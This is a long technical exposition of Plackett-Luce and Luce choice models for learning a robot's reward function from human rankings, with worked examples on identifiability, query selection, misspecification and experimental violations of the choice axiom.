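Normal errors violate the axiom, though only slightly in this example. The odds of picking A over B and of picking B over C are both 2.44 to one, so the axiom requires odds of 5.95 to one for A over C. The normal model gives 6.40. The normal and Gumbel models differ more in how often they predict large mistakes. At a gap of six points, a person with Gumbel errors picks the worse clip about once in 400 comparisons and a person with normal errors about once in 2,100, so a robot that assumes normal errors would change its estimates more after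 a single such mistake.

Normal and Gumbel noise also seem to behave similarly in longer rankings, at least in some settings. *Optimal Selection Using Algorithmic Rankings with Side Information* (2025) found that the two gave closely matching results for where one high-value item ends up in a noisy ranking. The strongest reason for a robot to use Gumbel noise may therefore be that it gives each ranking's probability as a simple product, which is easier to compute than the probability under normal noise.

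Assuming the wrong form for the reward function can also matter, but the effect takes more data to show. *Generalized Engression Models* (2026) simulated rankings of four items. In one setting, the Plackett-Luce model had the right noise but wrongly assumed linear rewards. With 500 observations, it still did better than a more flexible method. The two were close at 2,000, and at 10,000 the flexible method was ahead on all four measures.

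### The least committed distribution

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derive the exponential without any noisy impressions. They suppose that the robot's only information about the person's mistakes is that her choices fall short of the best available reward by ε on average. Of the many choice distributions that fit this description, they take the one with the highest *entropy*, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, which measures how unpredictable the choice is. Any other distribution would build in information that the robot does not have.

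To find it, one maximises the entropy while requiring that the probabilities sum to one and that the expected reward Σ pᵢRᵢ equals the best reward minus ε. Setting the derivative for each pᵢ to zero gives

−log pᵢ − 1 + λ + βRᵢ = 0

where λ and β are the multipliers for the two requirements. So pᵢ is proportional to exp(βRᵢ), which is the Luce-Shepard rule, and β takes whatever value produces the required shortfall. With rewards of 2, 1 and 0 and a shortfall of 0.425, β is 1 and the probabilities are the familiar 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Someone who picked A 79% of the time, C 21% of the time and B never would earn the same average reward. But her choices would have an entropy of only 0.75 bits, compared with 1.20, and the robot would need some reason to expect such a peculiar pattern.

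Jeon and colleagues overstate the similarity when they conclude that this rule is equivalent to Herbert Simon's idea of *satisficing*, in which people with limited time and attention settle for an option that is good enough. Simon's satisficer takes an option above a threshold, so she might choose A or B with equal probability and never C. In the derivation, only the person's average reward has to meet the threshold, and she still picks C 9% of the time.

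The derivation also treats each set of options separately, so it does not imply the axiom. Suppose the shortfall is a fixed trait of the person, so it is still 0.425 when the robot shows only A and B. She must then pick B 42.5% of the time, which makes β about 0.30 and the odds for A 1.35 to one. With C on offer, those odds were 2.72 to one. She follows the Luce-Shepard rule in both sets, but her odds differ. For the odds to stay constant, as the axiom requires, her shortfall would have to fall to 0.27 in the pair. The axiom follows only if β is the fixed trait, and maximum entropy provides no reason to think it is. Maximum entropy also does not cover later places in a ranking, for which the robot still needs the ranking postulate.

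### Feedback as a choice

Jeon and colleagues apply the rule to much more than comparisons. They call feedback a *reward-rational choice* if the robot can treat it as an approximately reward-maximising pick from a set of options, each corresponding to one or more trajectories. The options are the two clips in a pairwise comparison, and all the trajectories the person could have shown in a demonstration.

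Some of the options are less obvious. A person who switches the robot off as its arm heads for the crowded middle shelf could have let it finish, so the robot can infer that she prefers an arm that stops halfway to one that completes the motion. A pristine carpet beside a paved path suggests that people chose to walk round the carpet. Each kind of feedback can have its own β, and the robot can combine different kinds by multiplying their likelihoods, as it does with repeated comparisons.

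A ranking fits this scheme as a series of picks from a shrinking set. Its advantage over a demonstration is that the robot knows exactly which options the person saw. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot may misjudge the options when they are unstated, and so learn the wrong reward. More generally, they warn that a robot with a mistaken model of people may infer a worse reward function than a designer would have written by hand. The scheme's breadth makes it convenient to build on, but is not evidence that people follow the exponential rule when they flip a switch or rank clips.

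### The meaning of β

In the random utility model, the rationality coefficient β measures how small the errors are. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) gives the rule that Gumbel noise of scale 1/β leads to the Plackett-Luce model with values exp(βR). This is because R + G/β sorts the clips in the same order as βR + G. For two clips whose rewards differ by one point, the better one comes out on top with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−β)):

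| β | Standard deviation of each error | P(A above B), reward gap of 1 | P(A, B, C), rewards 2, 1, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.57 | 0.622 | 0.315 |
| 1 | 1.28 | 0.731 | 0.486 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.953 | 0.905 |

When β is zero, the person answers at random. At β = 0.5 she gets nearly four pairs in ten wrong, and at β = 3 about one in twenty. As β grows without limit, her choices approach a strict ordering by reward. If β is negative, she tends to pick the worse option. In the maximum-entropy derivation, a higher β corresponds to a smaller average shortfall.

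The word "rationality" is a little misleading, because blurry video or a tired viewer can lower β even when the viewer's reasoning is sound. β also means little without the scale of the rewards. The roughly 88% accuracy of the *FARPLS* participants with the plain interface corresponds to a β of 2 if the typical reward gap was one point, or 1 if it was two.

### Independent errors, equal errors and reward gaps

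Neither derivation shows that people's errors are independent across trajectories. Thurstone treated independence as a simplification and described two ways it could fail. Someone comparing two handwriting samples in a generous mood may overrate both, so her errors move in the same direction. Or an unusually fine sample may make the other look worse, so her errors move in opposite directions. Yellott notes that a mood cancels out of the comparison if it lifts every option by the same amount. But an influence on only some of the options still affects the ranking. For example, if a person is unsure today how much she minds a fast-moving arm, all the fast clips will rise or fall together. Experiments with similar options test for this kind of dependence.

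According to Yellott, if errors may depend on one another, their distribution cannot be identified from choices. A test of the axiom can refute the joint assumption that errors are independent, equally spread and Gumbel-distributed, but a failed prediction does not show which of the three was wrong.

Errors may also differ in size from clip to clip. Thurstone expected an ambiguous item to produce widely varying impressions, and he recommended the version of his law that assumes equal spreads only for rough measurement. Imagine six clips with the same reward, five of which the person judges almost without error. In the sixth, the arm hides the banana, and her impression is equally likely to be far too high or far too low. Every pairwise comparison splits evenly, so under the axiom each clip should come first one time in six. But the ambiguous clip comes first about half the time and last otherwise.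 Fitting Luce's rule to her first choices alone would therefore give that clip a higher estimated reward than the others.

Neither derivation shows that the reward gap alone determines how often people err. In Thurstone's general law, the probability depends on the gap divided by the spread of the difference between the two errors, and that spread can vary from pair to pair. Two clips that differ only in whether fruit falls are probably easier to compare than two that trade a better speed against a worse placement, even if the reward gap is one point in both cases. A person might answer the easy pair as if β were 3, and be right 95% of the time, but answer the hard pair as if β were 0.5, and be right 62% of the time. A robot that assumed a single β would attribute this difference to the person's preferences and infer a reward gap about six times as large for the easy pair.

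## The ranking probability as a likelihood for rewards

Even if people follow the Plackett-Luce model only roughly, the model is a practical likelihood because a computer can reliably find the rewards that best explain a set of rankings.

### Finding the best weights

Taking the logarithm of the Plackett-Luce formula turns its product over stages into a sum. With R(ξ) = ω·Φ(ξ), the *log-likelihood* of one ranking is

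log P(ξ₁, …, ξ_K | ω) = the sum, for i from 1 to K, of ω·Φ(ξᵢ) − log[exp(ω·Φ(ξᵢ)) + … + exp(ω·Φ(ξ_K))]

The robot adds up the log-likelihoods of all the rankings it has collected. The *maximum-likelihood estimate* is the ω that maximizes this total.

To find it, the robot needs the gradient, which is the direction in which a small change in ω raises the log-likelihood fastest. Each stage of a ranking contributes

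Φ(ξᵢ) − [pᵢᵢ Φ(ξᵢ) + … + pᵢ_K Φ(ξ_K)]

where pᵢⱼ is the model's probability that the person picks clip j at stage i. This is the features of the clip she picked minus the features the model expected her pick to have. If she keeps picking faster clips than the current weights predict, the gradient raises the weight on speed. At the maximum, the differences cancel out over all the stages.

Suppose clips A, B and C have a single feature with values 2, 1 and 0, and a person ranks them A, B, C. With a weight of 0, the expected feature value under the model is 1 at the first stage and 0.5 at the second. The person picks clips with values 2 and 1, so the gradient of the log-likelihood is (2 − 1) + (1 − 0.5) = 1.5. With a weight of 1, the expected values are 1.575 and 0.731, and the gradient falls to 0.425 + 0.269 = 0.694.

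The gradient shrinks because the log-likelihood is concave in ω, meaning that it never curves upwards. At each stage, its second derivative along any direction u is minus the variance of u·Φ under the model's choice probabilities. A variance is never negative, so the second derivative is never positive, even when summed over stages and rankings. Any peak is therefore the highest, and a simple hill-climbing algorithm can reach it from any starting point. This argument applies only when the reward is linear in ω. If a neural network computes the reward, there may be many separate peaks.

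Concavity doesn't guarantee a peak at a finite weight. In the example, the ranking A, B, C sorts the clips exactly by their feature, so a larger weight always makes the ranking more probable and the estimate grows without limit. If the person also gives the ranking B, A, C, the likelihood peaks at a weight of 1.28. A prior also makes the estimate finite. With the standard normal prior that Myers and colleagues put on each weight, the most probable weight after the single ranking A, B, C is 0.82.

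### Updating on a ranking

A single best estimate leaves out how sure the robot should be. For that it needs the posterior.

Suppose the robot has two hypotheses about the rewards of A, B and C. Under the first they are 2, 1 and 0, and under the second 0, 1 and 2. Both have a prior probability of 0.5. The person ranks the trajectories A, B, C. The likelihood of this ranking is 0.486 under the first hypothesis, as calculated earlier. Under the second, she picks A first with probability 0.090 and then B over C with probability 0.269, so the likelihood is 0.024. The posterior probability of the first hypothesis is therefore 0.486 / (0.486 + 0.024) = 0.95.

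| Order returned | Likelihood, rewards 2, 1, 0 | Likelihood, rewards 0, 1, 2 | Posterior of 2, 1, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.486 | 0.024 | 0.95 |
| B, A, C | 0.216 | 0.029 | 0.88 |
| A, C, B | 0.179 | 0.066 | 0.73 |
| C, A, B | 0.066 | 0.179 | 0.27 |
| B, C, A | 0.029 | 0.216 | 0.12 |
| C, B, A | 0.024 | 0.486 | 0.05 |

The order A, C, B is weaker evidence for the first hypothesis than B, A, C, although each differs from A, B, C by one swap. If the second hypothesis were true, a person who put A first by mistake would still be likely to put C ahead of B.

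The thirteen weights are continuous, so the robot can't list every hypothesis. Myers and colleagues instead sample from the posterior with the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, which repeatedly proposes a small random change to the weights and accepts or rejects it. The decision depends only on the ratio of two posterior probabilities, so the constant that would make them sum to one cancels out. The algorithm therefore has to compute only the value of the formula at each proposed set of weights, and the Plackett-Luce product is quick to compute.

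### What rankings cannot identify

As the worked example showed, we cannot determine from rankings whether a constant has been added to every reward. This is still true in the banana task, where the reward is a weighted sum of features. Every clip ends on exactly one of the three shelves, so the three shelf features always add up to one. Raising all three shelf weights by the same amount, say 5, therefore adds that amount to every clip's reward and leaves the log-likelihood unchanged.

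This has to be settled by some convention. In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) require the weights to sum to zero and limit their overall size. Myers and colleagues instead use a prior that favours small weights wherever the rankings provide no information.

The robot also cannot separate the size of the rewards from the rationality coefficient β, because the formula contains only their product, βω. Someone with strong preferences who answers carelessly looks the same as someone with mild preferences who answers carefully. Zhu and colleagues fix β at 1, so their estimated weights reflect both. The robot can still find one person's favourite trajectory, because the order of the rewards is the same either way. But if it adds up two people's estimated rewards to find a compromise, the more consistent person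 will have more influence, whether or not she cares more about the outcome.

Even weights that rankings could identify in principle may remain unknown because of the queries the robot used. Zhu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimation error after n queries with d features is at most a constant times √((d + log(1/δ)) / n), so halving the bound takes about four times as many queries. But they measure the error only along directions in which the compared options' features differed, so the bound does not cover the speed weights if speed never varied within a query.

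A robot can act badly even when its reward function fits the data well. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four options in which always choosing the option with the highest estimated reward loses at least 0.1 in expected reward, however many comparisons the robot has. This happens because an option that rarely appears in the comparisons can get a high estimate by luck. They propose subtracting a margin for uncertainty from each estimate before choosing, which makes the expected loss shrink as data accumulate.

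### A full ranking or its pairs

A ranking of six clips contains 15 pairwise comparisons. Instead of using the Plackett-Luce formula, the robot could treat each of these as a separate answer under the Bradley-Terry model, as OpenAI did when it trained its language model InstructGPT on human rankings. Because the two models give the same probabilities for every pair, both methods converge to the true weights if people follow Plackett-Luce, as Zhu and colleagues show.

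The split method loses some accuracy because it ignores the dependence among the pairs. If A is above B and B is above C, then A must be above C, so comparing A with C adds nothing. Zhu and colleagues prove that with many rankings, the estimate from the full likelihood has the smaller variance. With a limited number of rankings, their error bound for the full likelihood is looser because it grows with the square of K, while the bound for the split method has no such factor. They think this is probably due to a loose proof rather than a real disadvantage of the full likelihood.

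Their variance formulas have a simple solution when the person finds all the clips almost equally good. The table gives the number of separate comparisons of random pairs from the same clips that would be as informative as one ranking.

| Clips ranked | Pairs in the ranking | Worth with the full likelihood | Worth when split into pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.33 | 2.25 |
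| 6 | 15 | 7.10 | 6.43 |
| 10 | 45 | 14.14 | 12.27 |

For six clips, splitting loses only about a tenth of the information, but the loss approaches a quarter as rankings get longer. Picking only the best of six would be worth 1.67 comparisons, so most of the information comes from the later places, and that information depends on the ranking postulate. If people rank the lower places carelessly, or by eliminating the worst clips, the figure of 7.10 is too high.

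Splitting a ranking into pairs is more dangerous when the robot needs to know how certain it is. When the person is nearly indifferent among the trajectories, a robot that counts the 15 pairs as independent answers overestimates its information by a factor of 2.33. In the example with two hypotheses, multiplying the three pairwise likelihoods for A, B, C gives the first hypothesis a posterior of 0.98 instead of 0.95. After a few more rankings, the robot might stop asking questions too early.

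Later work is divided on which method is better in practice. *A unified analysis of likelihood-based estimators in the Plackett--Luce model* (2023) predicts that the split estimate will behave much like the full one in large samples. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) reports that Lee, Yi and Oh proved that longer rankings can improve data efficiency if the robot chooses informative observations, which earlier analyses had not shown. They also found that a method based on splitting was faster and did better in experiments on the same rankings. The two findings are compatible because a theorem about variance assumes that the model is true and the optimiser works perfectly.

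*Beyond Pairwise Feedback* also describes a result by Xu and Kankanhalli about people who are almost perfectly consistent. Suppose A beats B 99% of the time and C beats B 99% of the time. Bradley-Terry and Plackett-Luce then both predict an even split between A and C. If A instead beats B 99.9% of the time, they predict that A beats C 91% of the time. A robot would need hundreds of answers to detect the difference between 99% and 99.9%. Xu and Kankanhalli prove that Plackett-Luce is less sensitive to such small changes than Bradley-Terry, though both are fragile.

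### Groups of people with different rewards

The strongest theoretical argument for longer queries is that pairwise comparisons can make a mixed population look like one indifferent person. Suppose half the people have rewards of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C, the other half have 0, 1 and 2, and the robot doesn't know who gave which answer. Then 73% of the first group and 27% of the second pick A over B, so the pooled answers split evenly. They also split evenly on the other two pairs.

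If people rank all three clips, the order A, B, C has probability (0.486 + 0.024) / 2 = 0.255, and so does C, B, A. The other four orders each have probability 0.122. An indifferent person would give each of the six orders with probability 1/6, or 0.167, so one could tell the two cases apart with enough rankings.

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) describes a related problem with anonymous choices between two options, where lasting disagreement looks the same as forced choices by people with no preference. According to the paper, a better estimator would not help because the data lack the information needed to distinguish them. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) cites work by Chidambaram and colleagues that reaches a similar conclusion about hidden groups and argues for richer feedback, such as preferences over three options instead of two.

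Rankings of three clips can show that a population is mixed, but they may not show what the groups want. Zhao, Piech and Xia (2016), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models*, prove that two groups are not identifiable from three options, meaning that two different populations can produce exactly the same rankings. Their proof contains a recipe for such cases, which gives, for example:

| | Share of people | Chance of A, B, C coming first |
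|---|---|---|
| Population 1, first group | 70% | 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 |
| Population 1, second group | 30% | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 |
| Population 2, first group | 20% | 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 |
| Population 2, second group | 80% | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 |

In both populations, A comes first 52% of the time, second 29.3% and third 18.7%, and B and C are interchangeable, so each of the six orders has the same probability in population 1 as in population 2. No algorithm could therefore tell the populations apart using only rankings of A, B and C, even though everyone in population 1 likes A best and a fifth of population 2 likes it least.

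With more options, the ambiguity goes away. Myers and colleagues rely on another theorem by Zhao and colleagues, which says that M groups are *generically identifiable* from rankings of K ≥ 6 clips if

M ≤ floor((K − 2) / 2)!

Here floor means rounding down, and the exclamation mark is a factorial. "Generically" means that randomly chosen rewards and group sizes have zero probability of being an exception. Six clips per query are enough for two groups, eight for six and ten for 24. The original theorem assumes that people rank every option. Myers and colleagues extend it to queries of K clips from a larger collection, since people can't be asked to rank all the clips in a collection of 351. They argue that if two sets of reward functions and group sizes differ, they must differ on some set of K clips, and the theorem rules out their giving the same answers to a query about those clips.

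The bound is sufficient but not necessary. For two groups, Zhao and colleagues prove a stronger result that has no exceptions and needs only four options. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* (Zhao and Xia, 2019) shows that two groups are also identifiable if people pick only their favourite from sets of two, three and four options. So a mixed population requires queries with more than three clips, but not necessarily rankings. Rankings are still more efficient because they give more information per query.

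These theorems assume unlimited data, a known number of groups and people who all follow Plackett-Luce. Fitting too many groups can produce a convincing but arbitrary division of people. Zhao and colleagues point to an earlier analysis of an Irish election that divided voters into four blocs using rankings of five candidates. Four groups aren't identifiable from rankings of five options, so a different set of blocs might have explained the votes equally well. With more than one group, the log-likelihood also stops being concave, because it contains the logarithm of a sum of ranking probabilities. It has at least one duplicate peak, since swapping the names of the groups doesn't change its value.

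### Choosing the next query

A robot with a likelihood can calculate which query would probably teach it the most. The *information gain* of a query Q is the expected reduction in the entropy of the robot's beliefs about ω once it sees the answer x. An equivalent formula is easier to compute:

information gain = H(x | Q) − the average over ω of H(x | Q, ω)

The first term is the entropy of the answer according to the robot's current beliefs. The second is the entropy that would remain if the robot already knew ω, averaged over the values of ω it considers possible. A good query therefore has an answer that the robot can't predict but the person would give consistently.

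The robot that gives equal probability to the rewards 2, 1, 0 and 0, 1, 2 for clips A, B and C expects an even split between A and B, so the first term is 1 bit. Under either hypothesis, the person picks the better clip 73% of the time, which leaves 0.84 bits of entropy and an information gain of 0.16 bits. For A against C, the first term is still 1 bit, but the person picks the better clip 88% of the time, so the gain rises to 0.47 bits. Ranking all three clips yields 0.52 bits, so adding B to the query helps only a little. If two clips had identical features, the robot could not predict the answer, but the answer's probabilities would not depend on ω, so the gain would be zero.

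The subtraction keeps the robot from asking such useless questions. Myers and colleagues compare information gain with *volume removal*, an earlier objective that Sadigh and colleagues used for robot trajectories. Volume removal favours questions whose answers would shrink the unnormalised posterior a lot. Two nearly identical clips score well because each answer has a probability of about one half under every ω, even though the answer gives no information about which ω is right.

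To find a query, Myers and colleagues first draw 100 samples of the weights and group sizes from the posterior. For each sample, they simulate one ranking and compare its probability under that sample with its average probability under all 100. This lets them estimate a query's gain without summing over all 720 orders. Six clips out of 351 make about 2.5 trillion possible sets, too many to check, so they start with one set and repeatedly replace one clip, mostly keeping changes that raise the estimated gain (simulated annealing).

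The method picks the best next query without planning the whole series. Finding the best series is NP-hard, so no fast general algorithm is known, and Myers and colleagues note that choosing one query at a time can do much worse than the best series. It still beat random queries on most of their measures. In *Comparing Few to Rank Many*, Thekumparampil, Hiranandani and colleagues (2024) instead plan a small collection of queries together, using *D-optimal design*, which chooses queries to maximize the determinant of the information matrix. That matrix comes from the same feature variances that make the log-likelihood concave, and a large determinant means a small region of uncertainty around the estimated weights.

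*Improving through Interaction* approximates the first term of the information gain by calculating the entropy of the answer under the single most probable ω, rather than averaging the predictions over all the robot's beliefs. This makes sense when the beliefs have one narrow peak. It fails in the example with two opposite hypotheses, because the answers are equally noisy under either hypothesis, so the difference between the two terms of the information gain is zero for every query.

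The same paper describes geometrically which clips the robot will show. The first term favours clips that the current estimate scores equally, and the second favours clips whose features are far apart. The resulting queries are easy to answer but don't necessarily show good behaviour. As the estimate approaches the person's real preferences, clips that tie under the estimate also tie under her real reward function, often at a mediocre level. She may then see no improvement even though the robot has learned almost everything it needs.

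### When people do not follow the model

Everything so far assumes that some ω reproduces the way people rank. If none does, maximum likelihood still converges, but to a compromise. Let P*(x | Q) be the actual probability that people return the ranking x for query Q. As rankings accumulate, the estimate approaches the ω that minimises the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*

the sum over all rankings x of P*(x | Q) × log[P*(x | Q) / P(x | Q, ω)]

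averaged over the queries the robot uses. The divergence is zero if the model matches people's behaviour exactly. Otherwise, it penalises the model most heavily for giving a very low probability to rankings that people often return.

The mixed population of A, B and C lovers shows how odd the compromise can be. Suppose the robot wrongly assumes that everyone has the same reward function and fits one value per clip. The result depends on which kind of answer it collects (A's reward is set to 0 each time):

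| Answers collected | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite of the three | 0 | −0.43 | 0 |
| Full rankings | 0 | 0.11 | 0 |
| Pairwise comparisons, all pairs equally often | 0 | 0 | 0 |

People rank B first only 24% of the time, so first choices make it look like the worst clip. They rank it second 51% of the time, and the full rankings make it look slightly the best, although neither group prefers it. If people followed the model, all three kinds of answer would lead to the same rewards, apart from random error. A robot could therefore treat a disagreement between those rewards as a warning that the model doesn't fit. It could also compare how often each order is predicted with how often people give it. The fit to the full rankings predicts the order A, B, C 16.9% of the time, but people give it 25.5% of the time.

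For pairwise comparisons, setting the gradient to zero makes each clip's predicted number of wins equal to its actual number. If every pair appears equally often, the fitted rewards order the clips by the share of comparisons they win, known as the *Borda count*. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves a similar result for language models trained directly on pairwise choices from people with different preferences.

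The Borda count is a reasonable way to combine votes, but it is not the average of people's rewards. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* points out that anonymous preferences cannot reveal that average. Suppose half the people prefer A to B by 4 points and the other half prefer B to A by 1 point. A leads by 1.5 points on average and wins 62.5% of the comparisons. A would win the same share if everyone preferred it, half by 1 point and half by 0.08 points, but its average lead would be only 0.54 points.

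The compromise is an average over queries, so it also depends on which queries the robot chooses. If the model is right, choosing queries well only speeds up learning, but if it is wrong, the choice can also change which reward the robot learns. The robot also uses the same wrong model to calculate the information gain of each query. Collecting more rankings won't reveal the mistake by itself, because the posterior of a misspecified model usually keeps narrowing around the compromise just as it would around the true reward.

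## Laboratory tests with similar options and changed choice sets

In a 1960 review of Luce's book, the economist Gerard Debreu described a music lover whose choices would break the axiom without seeming strange. As *Extending the Bounds of Rationality* (Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers, 2006) retells the example, she usually prefers a recording of Beethoven's Eighth Symphony to one of the Debussy quartet. But when a second recording of the Eighth becomes available, by the same orchestra under a different conductor, she is most likely to choose the Debussy.

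Suppose a listener chooses a recording of Beethoven's Eighth over a Debussy recording 60% of the time. A second recording of the Eighth, with a different conductor, is then added, and she likes it as much as the first. Under the axiom, the Debussy's share must fall from 40% to 25%, because the three probabilities are in the ratio 3 : 3 : 2. But if she chooses a composer first and then a conductor, the Debussy keeps its 40% and each Beethoven gets 30%. The odds of the original Beethoven against the Debussy then fall from 1.5 to 0.75. This is the *duplicates problem*. Transport researchers illustrate it with a commuter who can drive or take a blue bus, and who is no more likely to take a bus when the company adds a red one.

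In this example the odds change enough to change the favourite. A smaller shift would also violate the axiom, but Rieskamp and colleagues regard a change of favourite as the more remarkable failure. Such a change is evidence against any model that gives each option a fixed value and in which an option's probability of being chosen rises with its own value and falls with its rivals' values. Replacing the exponential with another function would therefore not solve the problem.

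Robot clips can easily be near-duplicates. Two of the 351 banana clips may differ only in where on the shelf the banana ends up.

### Experiments with near-copies

Debreu offered no data for his argument, but the psychologist Amos Tversky supplied some in 1972. Using three kinds of material, he found that adding an option similar to one of the existing two tends to help the dissimilar one, which is called the *similarity effect*. Trueblood and colleagues (2013) report in *Not Just for Consumers* that in his experiments, all eight participants showed it when choosing between gambles, six of eight when choosing between candidates, and three of eight in a perceptual task. On these counts alone, only the gamble result is convincing. If people without the effect were equally likely to lean either way, all eight would lean in the predicted direction 0.4% of the time, and six or more would do so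 14% of the time.

Tversky explained the effect with a theory called *elimination by aspects*. A person picks one desirable aspect at random, with a probability proportional to its weight, and drops every option that lacks it. She repeats this until one option remains. With options A, B and C,

P(A, {A, B, C}) = [u(a) + u(ab) × P(A, {A, B}) + u(ac) × P(A, {A, C})] / K

Here u(a) is the weight of the aspects that only A has, u(ab) the weight of those that A shares with B alone, u(ac) the same for A and C, and K the total weight of all such aspects, including those of B and C. If the options share nothing, this is Luce's rule. For example, suppose A is a top-shelf clip whose only aspect is being near other food, and B and C are near-copies of each other whose only aspect is having plenty of room. If both aspects have weight 1, A wins half the time and B and C a quarter each. A would also win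 half the time without C.

Trueblood and colleagues looked for the similarity effect in a task with no products or prices. Participants saw three black rectangles and pressed a key for the one with the largest area. Two had equal areas but different proportions, and the third had the same area and nearly the same shape as one of them. Of the 62 students, who each completed 720 trials, 69% showed the effect, and the average difference was statistically significant (p = 0.006). The third rectangle resembled one of the other two in half the critical trials and the other in the rest, so a general preference for one shape largely cancels out.

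Every student saw both kinds of set, which matters because combining the choices of people with different tastes can produce a similarity effect even if each person obeys the axiom. If different people see different sets, an experiment cannot distinguish this effect from a change in each person's odds.

### Decoys and compromises

A near-copy that is slightly worse than the original has the opposite effect, in that it tends to attract choices to the original. Marketing researchers call this the *attraction effect*. In the rectangle version, with 53 students, the third rectangle was a decoy, a little smaller than one of the two equal ones. In one pair of sets, participants chose one rectangle, A, 56% of the time and its rival, B, 41% of the time when the decoy resembled A, compared with 45% and 51% when it resembled B. The odds of choosing A over B therefore fell from 1.37 to 0.88, although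 hardly anyone chose the decoy.

These averages are harder to explain than the similarity effect. In any random utility model, even one with correlated errors or a mixture of people, an extra option can only take choices away from the others. Since the decoy took 3% in the first set, people would have to choose the rectangle between 56% and 59% of the time when the only alternative was the other non-decoy rectangle. The second set, where the decoy took 4%, implies between 45% and 49%. These ranges don't overlap, so unless the gap is sampling error, the decoy must have changed how people saw the other two rectangles.

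The effect was clearest when the decoy was worse than the original only on the dimension where the original was already weaker. With that decoy, 69% of participants showed the effect. A decoy that was worse on the original's stronger dimension had no significant effect, as in the first consumer studies of 1982.

A third kind of violation is the *compromise effect*, in which people favor an option when it lies between two extremes. In 1989 the marketing researcher Itamar Simonson had people choose among cameras. When he offered two, a medium one and a more extreme one, people were roughly indifferent between them. When he offered the medium camera with both a cheap basic one and an expensive high-quality one, people chose the medium one more often than either extreme. Under the axiom, people who are indifferent within each pair should choose each of the three cameras equally often. If some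 people cared mainly about price and others mainly about quality, the opposite effect would occur, because the added extreme camera would take buyers mostly from the medium one.

Tversky and Simonson later proposed that people compare each option with every other on offer and count a disadvantage for more than an equal advantage. In their theory, part of an option's value is the sum, over its rivals, of

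advantages / (advantages + inflated disadvantages)

Suppose the cameras score (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) on quality and cheapness, and a disadvantage of size x counts as x + x². When the medium camera is paired with either extreme, both cameras get 1 / (1 + 2) = 0.33. When all three are available, the medium camera gets 0.33 + 0.33 = 0.67. Each extreme gets 0.33 against the medium camera and 2 / (2 + 6) = 0.25 against the opposite extreme, for a total of 0.58. But the theory does not explain the similarity effect, and Rieskamp and colleagues prove that elimination by aspects cannot produce the compromise effect. A roboticist who wants to replace Luce's rule therefore can't rely on either theory alone to explain both effects.

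The compromise effect was also weaker with rectangles. Trueblood and colleagues tested 63 students, and 66% of those whose data they kept showed the effect, but the average difference fell just short of significance on a two-sided test (p = 0.054). They argue that a one-sided test would be justified because they had predicted the direction.

Researchers have reported context effects in elections, memory tasks and in-store purchases, but they disagree about how general the attraction effect is. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, acknowledge dozens of consumer studies that found the effect but argue that it is restricted in scope. Brendl and colleagues (2023), in *Preferential Attraction Effects with Visual Stimuli*, say that researchers have seldom found it in preferences among visual options. They suggest that the effect may depend on the type of attribute, and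 they distinguish visual quantities, which people perceive as magnitudes (such as length or brightness), from visual qualities (such as colour, shape or position).

Robot clips vary both in quantities, such as speed, and in positions, such as the choice of shelf. This makes it hard to predict whether adding a slightly worse clip would produce an attraction effect, so no simple correction to the reward estimates would be safe.

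### Pairwise comparisons can fail too

An experiment by Jerome Busemeyer in 1985 shows that people can violate the axiom even when they choose between only two options at a time. Participants chose between a sure amount and one of two gambles, and he paid them according to the outcomes. Both gambles had an average payoff of zero, but their standard deviations were 5 cents and 50 cents.

| Sure alternative | Chose the low-risk gamble | Chose the high-risk gamble |
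|---|---|---|
| Lose 1 cent | 75% | 56% |
| Gain 1 cent | 30% | 50% |

If each option had one value, we could work out the odds between the two gambles by comparing each with the same sure amount. The first row implies odds of 2.4 to one for the low-risk gamble, but the second implies odds of 2.3 to one for the high-risk gamble. Busemeyer and Townsend explain this with the same logic as Thurstone's general law. Two cents make a visible difference next to a gamble that varies by 5 cents, but hardly any next to one that varies by 50. A robot can therefore still encounter violations of the axiom when it asks only pairwise questions.

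### How much data a test needs

In his 1959 book, Luce considered testing the axiom by comparing the odds of choosing one option over another with and without a third option present. His rough calculation suggested that this would take thousands of choices, according to *Fundamental Limits of Testing the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Discrete Choice* (Seshadri and Ugander, 2020). That estimate is about right for moderate violations. For example, if the true odds are 2 to 1 in the pair and 1.5 to 1 in the set of three, and the third option gets 10% of the choices, a researcher needs about 1,700 choices, half from each set, to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% level.

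The axiom is much harder to test on larger collections of choice sets. Seshadri and Ugander prove a lower bound on the number of choices that the best possible test needs to detect the violation that is hardest for it to find. Apart from a correction for how the sets overlap, this minimum grows with the square root of d, the sum of the sizes of all the sets under study. If those are all the subsets of n options, d is n × 2ⁿ⁻¹, so ten more options raise the minimum roughly thirtyfold. If they are only pairs, the minimum grows in proportion to n. The axiom can be violated in far more ways than it can be obeyed, and a violation could be confined to sets that the researcher has barely sampled.

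The standard statistical tests fall short of this limit. Seshadri and Ugander describe simulations in which the tests often rejected data that a Luce model had generated, even with extremely large samples, and often accepted data from other models. A few dozen rankings from a robot's user are therefore very unlikely to show whether that user obeys the axiom in general, and a test that finds no violation is weak evidence that none exists. Researchers are much more likely to detect a violation if they suspect a particular one and collect all their data on it, as in the experiments with decoys and near-copies.

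In his 1977 review, *The choice axiom after twenty years*, Luce wrote that the axiom's greatest strength was perhaps as a "canon of probabilistic rationality", rather than as a description of how people choose. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues take this remark as their starting point. A standard of rational choice can survive experiments in which people violate it, but a robot uses the axiom to interpret what people actually do, so those experiments count fully against that use. It is also debatable whether Debreu's music lover is being irrational, since treating two recordings of the same symphony as one option seems perfectly sensible.

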